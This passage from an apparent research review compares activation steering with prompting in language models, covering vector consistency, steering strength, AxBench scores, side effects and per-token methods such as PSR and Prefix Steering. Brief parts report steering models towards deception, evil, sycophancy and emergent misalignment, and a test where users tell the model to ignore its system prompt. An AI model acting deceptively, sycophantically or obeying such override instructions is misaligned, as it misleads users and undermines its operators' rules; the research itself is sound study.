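How closely the example pairs agreed in direction was a better guide to whether steering would work. Suppose the activations in one pair differ by (4, 1) and those in another by (−2, 1). The mean difference is (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the first difference and −0.32 with the second. Adding the mean to the activations of an input that resembles the second pair moves them away from the behaviour. In Braun and colleagues' data, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals where the individual differences pointed the same way as their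 mean. It also worked better where the two groups of activations overlapped less along v.

Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't resolve such disagreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs. In most datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95. A vector can therefore be a stable estimate of the mean and still represent many of the inputs poorly.

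Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report a result that is compatible with this, although it seems to contradict it. Across 50 behaviours, they found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked (a correlation of −0.045). But they measured the size of the average difference, whereas Braun and colleagues measured its consistency and compared the gap between the groups with the spread within them. The average difference can be large even when the examples are widely scattered.

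Some failures may also be due to a badly chosen layer or strength. Robertson and colleagues think this is common, and that a useful vector often exists where a fixed setting fails. But no choice of layer or strength lets a single vector match a direction that varies from one question to the next, and concepts with such directions scored lower even after the researchers' search. The correlation was −0.46, so this variation in direction accounts for about a fifth of the differences in score between concepts.

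### Why more strength stops helping

Bas and Novak built their vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 examples per behaviour, added them at layer 15 and tried strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours ranged from punctuation habits and pirate talk to neuroticism and deception. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As the strength increased, the trait score for most behaviours peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, but for a minority, mostly formatting behaviours, it kept rising. Coherence and relevance declined from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be added at higher strengths before the text broke down.

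Coherence can break down abruptly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that with vectors added to each of the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, all 313 replies passed a coherence threshold at a strength of 1, but only 63 did at 3 and only four at 5. These strengths aren't comparable with Bas and Novak's because so many layers were edited at once. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested 224 combinations of layer and strength in story writing. Strong steering in the middle layers gave the most control over whether a scene was calm or stormy, but coherence fell as strength rose. Steering from calm to stormy was easier than the reverse.

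Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this with a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and turns each context directly into logits. For a token z, let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. Steering at strength c then changes the original probability p(z) to

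p_c(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(c · M(z))

This is the linear change in the logits from the worked example. As the strength increases, the token with the highest M always becomes more probable and the one with the lowest M always becomes less probable. Every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the model can still produce a variety of words.

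When c is small, adding the vector increases the model's average prediction error on ordinary text by an amount roughly proportional to the square of c, so halving c cuts the increase to about a quarter.

Very strong steering also nearly removes the prompt's effect on the output, because real models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. In the two-dimensional example, suppose two prompts are at (0, 2) and (3, −1). Adding 100 times the vector (2, 1) moves them to (200, 102) and (203, 99), which point in almost the same direction, so after rescaling they give nearly identical logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength goes to infinity, the output depends only on v, so the model can no longer answer the question in the prompt. They found the predicted patterns in eleven models. With a joy vector at a strength of 200, the most likely next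 tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The total probability of the target concept never falls in the simplified model, but Bas and Novak's trait scores did fall. This is probably because the steered text degenerated, and repeated words are poor evidence of a personality trait. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that strong steering sometimes made a dash or a full stop the most likely token, instead of a word for the concept. Each bad token then becomes part of the context for the next one, although models sometimes recover, as a later section describes.

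### Where the examples' activations come from

The recipe leaves open which text the model should read and at which token to record. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only these two choices. They tested 20 target behaviours, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry, using many emojis, refusing and talking nonsense, on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each vector came from 16 source texts. A steered reply to a general question counted as a success only if a judge model found the target behaviour in it and the text was still readable. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

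| Text the model read | Recorded at the last token (%) | Averaged over all tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Answer alone | 21.6 | 19.8 |

The best source for a vector is a prompt without an answer. For emojis, it is a request to answer in an emoji-heavy style followed by a question, with the activations recorded just before the reply would begin. Activations from text full of emojis, without the request, give one of the weakest vectors. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector comes from a state in which the model is about to perform the behaviour. After the behaviour has appeared, the activations may still represent it, but they do not necessarily contain what makes the model produce it.

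Averaging over the request and the answer also worked fairly well, and on Qwen it worked slightly better than the source that was best overall. Partway through an emoji-filled answer, the model is still about to write more emojis, so the average includes some of the useful states. Ye and colleagues separated being about to answer from having answered by using 16 tasks that end as soon as the answer appears, such as giving "small" as the antonym of "big". Vectors recorded before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that already contained it.

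They also removed the component of the answer-based vectors that lay along a direction recorded before the behaviour. This lowered the success rate of the vectors from request and answer by 8 to 22 percentage points. The result is weaker evidence than the antonym test, because removing the component along any direction that produces a behaviour should weaken a vector for that behaviour.

A state recorded just before the behaviour also contains things that have nothing to do with the target, such as the question and the grammar of the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues remove them with a method they call tail subtraction:

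1. Write a full prompt with an instruction to talk about dogs, three complete examples, and a new question whose answer breaks off at "I feel less stressed with my".
2. Record the residual stream at the last token.
3. Run the model on the tail alone, meaning the final question and the unfinished answer, and record the same position.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first: s = h(full) − h(tail).
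5. Repeat for the other prompts and average the results.

The tail alone already prepares the model for a noun after "my". The cosine similarity between the full and tail states was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Both prompts end identically, so the difference s is the change that the instruction and examples make to the model's state when it would act on them.

For Gemma, averaging the full states without subtraction gave a success rate of 28.8%. Subtracting the states produced by ordinary contrasting prompts, which have neutral instructions and examples, raised it to 60.1%, and tail subtraction raised it to 86.3%. The same three methods gave 16.8%, 34.8% and 54.6% for Llama, and 40.6%, 58.4% and 72.5% for Qwen. These are the best results over a range of layers and strengths, so a user with one fixed setting should expect lower rates. In a separate check, Ye and colleagues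 chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. Vectors from the instruction and question still beat those from averaged answers by 20 to 29 points, but the check did not include tail subtraction.

Robertson and colleagues instead found that averaging over the tokens of a reply gave better vectors than recording at the last token of the prompt. The model had written those replies with the instruction in its context, so they resemble Ye and colleagues' combination of request and answer more than an answer alone. The models and concepts also differed. Braun and colleagues tested seven kinds of prompt, recording before the answer for some and at the answer token for others, and neither position was clearly better. They measured only a shift between two answer tokens, which is a much smaller change than getting a model to mention dogs when someone asks how to begin the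 day.

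## Steering measured against prompting

Someone who wants a model to mention dogs can add a steering vector or ask for it in the prompt. The success rates in the last section mostly compare vectors with each other, not with prompting. When researchers test both, prompting usually works better for bringing a topic into a reply, and it does less damage to the rest of the answer. Steering works better on some other tasks, such as making a small model write in lowercase or keeping a model to a rule that the user tries to cancel.

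### How AxBench scores a reply

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built around Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model must answer an ordinary question while working in an unrelated concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". Each test set has 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of SAE features. The steering methods are trained on 144 example replies per concept, half of which contain the concept.

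A judge model gives each steered reply three marks of 0, 1 or 2: one for expressing the concept (C), one for addressing the question (I) and one for fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), with O = 0 if any mark is 0

A reply that gets the full 2 marks for concept and fluency but 1 for addressing the question scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A reply that repeats "apple tree" and ignores the question scores 0, as does an excellent answer that never mentions apple trees. Unsteered models therefore score close to zero however well they answer. An average of 0.9 could mean that 45% of replies are perfect and the rest score 0.

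For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes one prompt per concept that tells the model to always include the concept in its replies. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers try several strengths on five questions and score the best one on five others. Two of the methods below are more elaborate than the vectors in the last section. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens. Each column covers a separate list of concepts, taken from the SAE at the layer named.

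| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.676, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, averaged 0.615. Prompting and LoReFT are level on the 2B model, but on the 9B model prompting scores about 0.3 higher than every other method.

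The SAE score is probably too low. *AxBench* itself names poor feature labels as a possible cause. Jørgensen and Hansen used better-labelled features and came close to the LoRA score, but they still trailed prompting, partly because the clearer labels also improved the prompts.

The examples used to build the simple vectors may also have weakened them. These examples are replies that contain the concept with no request for it in the context, and Ye and colleagues found that text of this kind makes weak vectors.

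### What later methods changed

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, a method that trains vectors on pairs of replies to the same question, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the reply with the concept more probable than the other when the vector is added to the activations, and less probable when the vector's direction is removed from them. Unlike the bidirectional method in the last section, RePS doesn't keep the steered model close to the original, which would hardly ever mention apple trees in answer to a programming question. On the four Gemma 2 lists, RePS vectors scored 0.61 to 0.89, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for the bidirectional method.

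At layer 10 of the 2B model, the RePS vector beat the prompt, by 0.756 to 0.698. RePS versions of LoRA and LoReFT beat it on both of that model's lists. These are the cases where the model is worst at following a prompt. Larger models scored higher with both methods, but the vector got no closer to the prompt. It reached 83% of the prompt's score on Gemma 2 9B (at layer 20) and on Gemma 3 12B, and 82% on Gemma 3 27B, where the scores were 1.269 and 1.547. (The Gemma 3 models could write longer replies, so their higher scores are not due to size alone.)

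Prompting was also better at keeping a concept out of a reply, unless the user tried to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues compared a system prompt forbidding a behaviour with a steering vector applied in reverse, using 20 checkable behaviours similar to IFEval's constraints. The user then told the model to ignore the system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the system prompt scored 0.275 and the vector 0.734. The same kind of prompt scored 0.774 on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The larger model follows instructions better, including a user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

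Instructions can also lose their effect over a long conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a 20-turn test with Qwen3-8B and five AxBench concepts. With a system prompt, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71%. With the paper's own vector, which leaves out directions that other concepts share, it fell from 93% to 80%. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, it fell from 36% to 10% as the replies turned into repetitive loops. Applying a vector at every token therefore helps only if the text stays fluent.

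In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu argues that supporters of steering have little basis for their common claim that it uses fewer resources than a prompt, since a 100-token prompt takes up only about 2.5% of the memory for a context of 4,096 tokens. Wu advises researchers always to start with a prompting baseline.

### What steering costs in correct answers

AxBench's score for addressing the question measures relevance, so a wrong answer on the right topic can get full marks. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also measured correctness in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a written description of a behaviour into a set of SAE features and target activations. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after reasoning in writing. The researchers steered them towards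 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or misleading. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 |
| 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
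| 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer had the lowest accuracy on both models. Combining it with a written request recovered some of the lost accuracy. The combination also produced the strongest behaviour on the 8B model, but on the 70B model it produced weaker behaviour than Auto Steer alone.

The results behind these averages varied widely by behaviour. Replies to exam questions are already professional and analytical, so steering for those qualities changed little. Humour and emotion were nearly absent without an intervention. Steering the 8B model to be funny cut accuracy to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4. Steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted replies without a properly tagged answer as wrong,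 so some of these losses come from replies that became incoherent before reaching an answer.

They attribute the damage to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours, because prompting for the same behaviours did no harm. But prompting also had little effect on behaviour, raising the average by 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model. A prompt that doesn't make a model funnier will naturally leave its accuracy unchanged. A fairer test would compare the model's accuracy under a prompt and a vector that make it equally funny.

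Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, varying the strength of each adjustable method and plotting the concept score against various side effects. The table shows some of their results for the 2B model, at the strength with the best AxBench score. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

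| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

*HyperSteer* (2025) describes a second network that turns a written steering request into a steering vector. A-PSR is a version of Prompt Steering Replacement, the method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). This method varies the steering strength from token to token, as the next section explains. A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, so the benchmark's original ranking no longer holds for the best methods.

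Yang and colleagues then averaged eleven side effects, including losses in mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. Steering can express a concept more strongly than the model-written prompt, but on this wider measure, every activation method that did so also did more damage.

The side effects also depended on the language. Yang and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each method's gain in overall score with its gain in English. On the 2B model, prompting kept all of its English gain, A-PSR kept 92% and the difference in means kept 46%. For most methods, the replies expressed the concept about as strongly as in English but were less relevant and less fluent.

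Steering for a harmless aim can also weaken other behaviour that developers trained into the model.

### Tuning, judges and the choice of models

On AxBench, the steering methods got far more tuning than the prompts. Wu and colleagues ran 72 training trials for each combination of method and objective on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models, then chose a steering strength for each concept. The prompt was a single draft. The gap between the two kinds of prompt in the last table shows that wording matters, so a few rounds of revision would probably have increased prompting's lead.

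Unequal tuning is a bigger problem when steering beats prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* also compares the two on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions. On Gemma 2 9B, its vector beat prompting by 92.2 to 71.9 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It also won by 82.4 to 70.4 on personality and by 89.4 to 76.7 on emotions, but lost by 0.84 to 1.03 on AxBench. The prompts were short instructions like "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." On TruthfulQA, the model scored 79.5 with no intervention, so the prompt lowered its score. When all settings except the strength were shared across concepts instead of tuned for each one, the vector's lead barely shrank on truthfulness and emotions but halved on personality. Tuning those settings therefore explains little of the lead on truthfulness and emotions, but a better prompt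 might still have closed some of the gap.

A vector's score also depends on the examples used to build it. In the same paper's trial with ten AxBench concepts, about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. An unfiltered vector lost 46% of its score because it pointed largely towards the topic, while the filtered one lost 12%. A low score may therefore reflect badly balanced examples as much as a limit of steering.

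An AxBench score is best read as a measure of compliance with an odd demand. The harmonic mean gives zero to a reply that ignores the question, but the benchmark still rewards putting apple trees into an answer where the user has no use for them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that many of the concepts are very fine-grained and that the test questions were sampled at random rather than designed around the concepts.

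Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge mistakenly gave a concept mark of 0 to some replies that clearly matched the target topic. Their small trial with students found no clear bias towards any method. For *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, 23 people rated 296 replies to AxBench questions, and their ranking of five methods matched the judge's. The five did not include prompting, so this doesn't show whether the judge treats prompted and steered replies alike.

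Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This objection is irrelevant to someone choosing a method, who benefits from that training regardless. It matters more to a researcher testing whether a direction represents a concept, because the direction may do so even if steering with it works less well than prompting.

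Most of these results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none from a model released in 2026. Results on larger models are mixed. Llama 3.3 70B stayed much more coherent under Auto Steer than the 8B model, but the gap between prompts and RePS vectors was as wide on Gemma 3 27B as on Gemma 2 9B. None of the comparisons used a model's built-in reasoning, and the one that included Qwen3-8B switched it off. Newer models follow instructions better, which should raise the prompt's score, but it is unclear how well vectors would do on them.

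### Vectors made from instructions

AxBench tests topics. The strongest case for steering on the constraints that IFEval checks comes from *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024). They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON. They then averaged the difference in activations at the last token of each pair of prompts and scaled it to a length of 1, which gave a direction u for the instruction.

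For format instructions, the strength adapts to the current activation h:

c = z̄ − h · u

Here z̄ is the average of h · u over the prompts that contained the instruction. If z̄ is 5 and the current value of h · u is 2, the program adds 3 times u. If the current value is 6, it subtracts u. This brings every token to the level typical of prompts that contain the instruction, which avoids most overshooting.

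Stolfo and colleagues tested steering for format constraints on Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. With no instruction in the prompt, replies met the constraint about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the written instruction alone, replies met it 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Adding the vector to the written instruction noticeably improved results in two of the four models. The vector therefore captures part of the instruction, but it is much less effective than writing the instruction in the prompt.

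For each instruction, the researchers looked for a layer where steering helped on separate validation examples. If they found none, they left the model unsteered, and these averages include those cases. They also rejected any setting that produced suspiciously predictable text, a sign of repetition. For instructions to add a title in angle brackets, for example, some vectors made the model repeat "<". When the prompt didn't include the written instruction to use JSON, they found a useful layer in only one of the four models. A later section describes another failed attempt to steer towards JSON.

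Length was easier to steer. A vector derived from instructions such as "Be concise" shortened Phi-3's replies more and more as its strength rose. One film plot went from 15 sentences at a strength of 0 to 3 at 20 and 1 at 40. When the prompt also set a maximum of one to five sentences, a strength of 20 improved compliance at every limit. A general push towards brevity makes any maximum easier to meet, so the vector doesn't need to encode a specific number of sentences. Vectors for an exact number of sentences also helped significantly in four cases out of five.

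For single words, the researchers built a vector from 20 requests to include the word and tested it on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B. It made both models use the word more often, with or without the written instruction. To exclude a word, subtracting this vector worked better than adding one built from instructions not to use the word. A vector built from instructions not to use "fish" raised the logit of "fish". When asked to explain a procedure without the word "step", the model wrote "By following these steps", but with the vector for including the word subtracted, it wrote "guide" instead. These results fit the earlier suggestion that naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it.

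GPT-4o measured the quality of the replies by writing up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then checking the replies against them. It was not shown the constraint. Steering for format lowered quality slightly in most models when the prompt included the written instruction, and somewhat more when it didn't. Steering alone lowered quality about as much as the written instruction alone. When steering was used to include or exclude words, the largest average drop was about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. Some individual replies were worse than that average suggests, including one that listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies.

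The vectors also worked on models without instruction tuning. Vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B improved the base version's format compliance more than vectors from the base model itself did. The base model could evidently use a direction that it represents less clearly on its own.

For a few constraints, the steering vector alone worked better than the written instruction. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B kept to a single letter case more reliably when steered than when prompted. A letter-case rule applies in the same way at every token, so adding a constant vector suits it. Steering did little for instructions to end the reply with a particular sentence, which require specific words at one point in the reply. The required sentence also differed from prompt to prompt, and the averaged vector encoded none of these sentences.

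## Why a constant vector does not act like a prompt

Most instructions, unlike a letter-case rule, matter more at some points in a reply than at others. An instruction to flatter the user, for example, matters much more when the model begins its verdict on the user's idea than when it writes the last word of "on the other hand". A constant vector adds the same amount at both points, but a prompt can act strongly at the first and weakly at the second because each token's attention query determines how much it takes from the prompt.

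### Measuring what a prompt does

*Steer Like the LLM* treats a prompt as a set of changes to the activations and measures them:

1. Give the model a question along with an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and save the reply.
2. Run the model on the instruction, the question and the saved reply, and record the residual stream at every token of the reply.
3. Run it again on the question and the same reply, without the instruction.
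4. Subtract the second recording from the first at each token.

The reply is identical in both runs, so the difference at token i, Δᵢ, is what the instruction contributed there. A constant vector could reproduce these differences only if they all had the same direction and length.

An instruction changes a model's activations by different amounts at different tokens, whereas a constant vector adds the same change each time. In layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly affected some tokens of the reply and hardly affected others. The changes were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn sycophantic or not. Other traits and models showed similar variation. The effect also varied by layer. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, and these layers alternated with layers where it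 affected more tokens.

A vector that is strong enough for the branching points is therefore too strong for the tokens in between. This probably contributes to the loss of fluency under strong steering. The adaptive strength that Stolfo and colleagues used doesn't solve the problem, because it brings every token to the same level along the steering direction, whereas under a prompt that level varies from token to token.

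### A coefficient for each token

The paper's alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), calculates the strength at each token from the activation h at that token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. The vector w and the number b act as a small detector for places where the prompt would have had an effect. If w · h + b is 2 at the start of a sentence, the program adds 2α times z. If the value is −1 in the middle of a stock phrase, the program adds nothing.

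Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. A variant trains the model to make the prompted reply more probable instead of matching activations. For personality traits, the training data include only coherent prompted replies that show the intended behaviour, so PSR can in principle do better than the prompt does on average.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The steering strength was set so that steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. All the steering methods except the difference in means were trained to imitate prompted activations.

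| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When only one layer was edited, varying the strength by token scored 9 to 25 points higher than using a constant vector with the same training. When every layer was edited, constant vectors did about as well as PSR, and both roughly matched the prompt or beat it.

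The activations suggest why constant vectors can catch up. The paper divides the distance between the steered and prompted changes by the size of the prompted change, so a perfect imitation scores 0 and a model with no steering scores 1. Methods that steer a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, which means they left the model further from its prompted state than no steering would have. In later layers the score fell below 1. A constant vector makes the same change at every token, but the following layers altered that change, and ten layers later it had begun to vary across tokens much as a prompt's does.

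Varying the strength helps more with format instructions. The next table gives the percentage of replies that followed 12 types of format instruction from IFEval. The trained methods here used the variant that makes the prompted reply more probable.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' vectors | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
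| Trained constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Written instruction and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

The trained constant vector had almost no effect on three of the four models, though its strength was fixed in advance and tuning it might have helped. Combining PSR with the written instruction gave the best results in the table but reduced coherence, which fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100 on Mistral 7B.

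Five of the 12 instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single direction for "use sections" can't supply. Without those five, PSR in all layers scored 5 to 11 points higher than the written instruction on three models, but lower on Gemma 2 9B (78.1 against 85.4). For several instruction types, training hardly brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's changes don't lie along one direction. PSR is also designed for single instructions, and it can't yet replace a full system prompt.

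### One altered token in place of a prompt token

PSR edits the tokens of the reply as the model writes them, while a prompt acts through tokens that stay in the context. Zhu and Zhu ask whether changing a token already in the context could have the same effect as adding one.

They compare two cases for a single attention head: appending a prompt token p after the last token t, and adding a vector r to the activation of t. Their theorem states that for a given query q, some r makes the head's output exactly the same in both cases. The condition is that there is a direction z with

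W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0

where W_K and W_V are the matrices that turn an activation into a key and a value. In other words, moving the token along z must change how much attention it receives without changing what it contributes. This is a mild requirement. An activation usually has thousands of dimensions and a head's value only around a hundred, so most directions leave the value alone, and only one of them needs to affect the attention.

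An example with single-number values shows how the match works. Suppose the last token has an attention weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the rest of the context has a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. The head's output is (1×2 + 4×1) / 5 = 1.2. Appending a prompt token with a weight of 3 and a value of 6 raises it to (1×2 + 3×6 + 4×1) / 8 = 3. Without the prompt token, the output is also 3 if the last token has the two tokens' combined weight of 4 and weighted average value of 5: (4×5 + 4×1) / 8 = 3.

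The vector that achieves this has two parts:

r = s(h_p − h_t) + c·z, with s = a_p / (a_t + a_p)

Here h_p and h_t are the activations of the two tokens, and a_p and a_t are their attention weights before normalisation. The first part moves the last token towards the prompt token, three quarters of the way in the example. This gives the last token the right value but usually changes its weight by the wrong amount. The number c is chosen so that the second part corrects the weight. The value stays right because z does not affect it.

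The prompted and steered outputs can differ when a later token has a different query. Suppose this query gives the prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 3, while everything else stays the same. The prompted output is now (2 + 6 + 4) / 6 = 2. The altered token still has a value of 5, and if r still multiplies its weight by four, the steered output is still 3. The outputs differ because the altered token merges the two tokens in one fixed proportion, while a head with a real prompt token in its context can attend to them in any proportion.

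The match survives any change of query that leaves two quantities alone: the weight of p relative to t, and the factor by which r multiplies the weight of t. At most two dimensions of the query affect these, so the same r still works for many other queries. For the rest, Zhu and Zhu prove a bound on the error:

error ≤ min(D, C·ρ)

Here ρ is the distance from the new query to the nearest query that preserves the match, and C is a constant that depends on the keys, the values and r. The error therefore grows at most linearly with ρ, and it can't exceed D, the largest distance between any two of the original values.

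The theorem extends to several prompt tokens and several steered ones, but each additional token can add another direction in which the query must not change. Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention, which includes normalisation and position information that the proof leaves out. The mismatch tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and with the number of steered tokens, so adding the same vector to more tokens doesn't necessarily make steering more like a prompt.

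None of this shows that steering can replace a prompt while a model writes freely. The theorem covers one head in one layer and holds all other activations fixed. In a real model, every head in the layer receives the same r, and Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads that can each be matched separately but not by the same vector. Changing one layer also changes the input to later layers, and changing one token in the reply changes the context for every token after it. The right r also varies with the prompt, context and query. In OLMo 3 7B, an r fitted to all heads at once pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference-in-means vector for safety, so the theory gives some reason to try ordinary vectors at a single token but does not guarantee that they will work.

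### Steering that stops after a few tokens

Zhu and Zhu call their practical method Prefix Steering. It adds an existing steering vector either at the last token of the prompt only, or there and at the first four tokens of the reply. They compared both versions with steering at every token and with prompting, on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, being positive, being polite, and two that concerned the format of answers to maths problems. They also tried COAST, which rotates the activation towards the steering direction without changing its length.

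For each model and task, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. They measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or on the maths problems themselves.

Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and it reduced accuracy less. Five tokens generally gave more control than one, but somewhat lower accuracy. Full steering still gave the most control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tested schedules that reduce the strength gradually or adapt it at each token. Some of these gave more control, but none consistently beat stopping early on both control and accuracy. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also supports limiting steering to a few tokens. Its vectors, trained to act on only a few prompt tokens, beat vectors applied to the whole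 sequence on AxBench.

Steering one token instead of several may require a stronger vector. If the positions receive equal attention, replacing a vector at k of them with a vector at one takes roughly k times the strength. If two positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength used to steer both. In OLMo 3 7B, of the strengths tested, the one given by this rule came closest to the attention output of full steering. It isn't necessarily the best setting, since imitating full steering can also reproduce its damage.

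A brief edit can have a lasting effect in two ways. The altered token stays in the context, so later tokens can keep attending to it. The edit also changes the first words of the reply, and the model then continues from those words. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered OLMo 3 7B only at the last token of a harmful request. The reply began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering, much as it might have if someone had prefilled that word. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations, but one could do so by keeping the opening words, recomputing their activations without the vector and checking whether the behaviour continues.

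Attention to the altered token would also make Prefix Steering consistent with the measurements in *Steer Like the LLM*. Each later token would attend to the altered token according to its own query, so the influence would vary across the reply, as a prompt's does, without anyone calculating a coefficient.

### When the instruction goes against a habit

The two maths tasks test whether a brief edit can affect something that happens much later. The model had to work through a problem and finish with a line beginning "The answer is". One task required the answer to be inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around it, and the other required plain text. Zhu and Zhu built each vector by averaging, over 50 problems, the change that the format instruction made to the activation at the last prompt token. They tested it on 400 other problems.

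Prompting worked well for getting boxed answers, but steering was more effective at getting plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers to maths problems, so an instruction to answer plainly has to override that tendency. Since the steering stopped long before the final line, its effect must have persisted through the reasoning, either in the altered activations or in the text.

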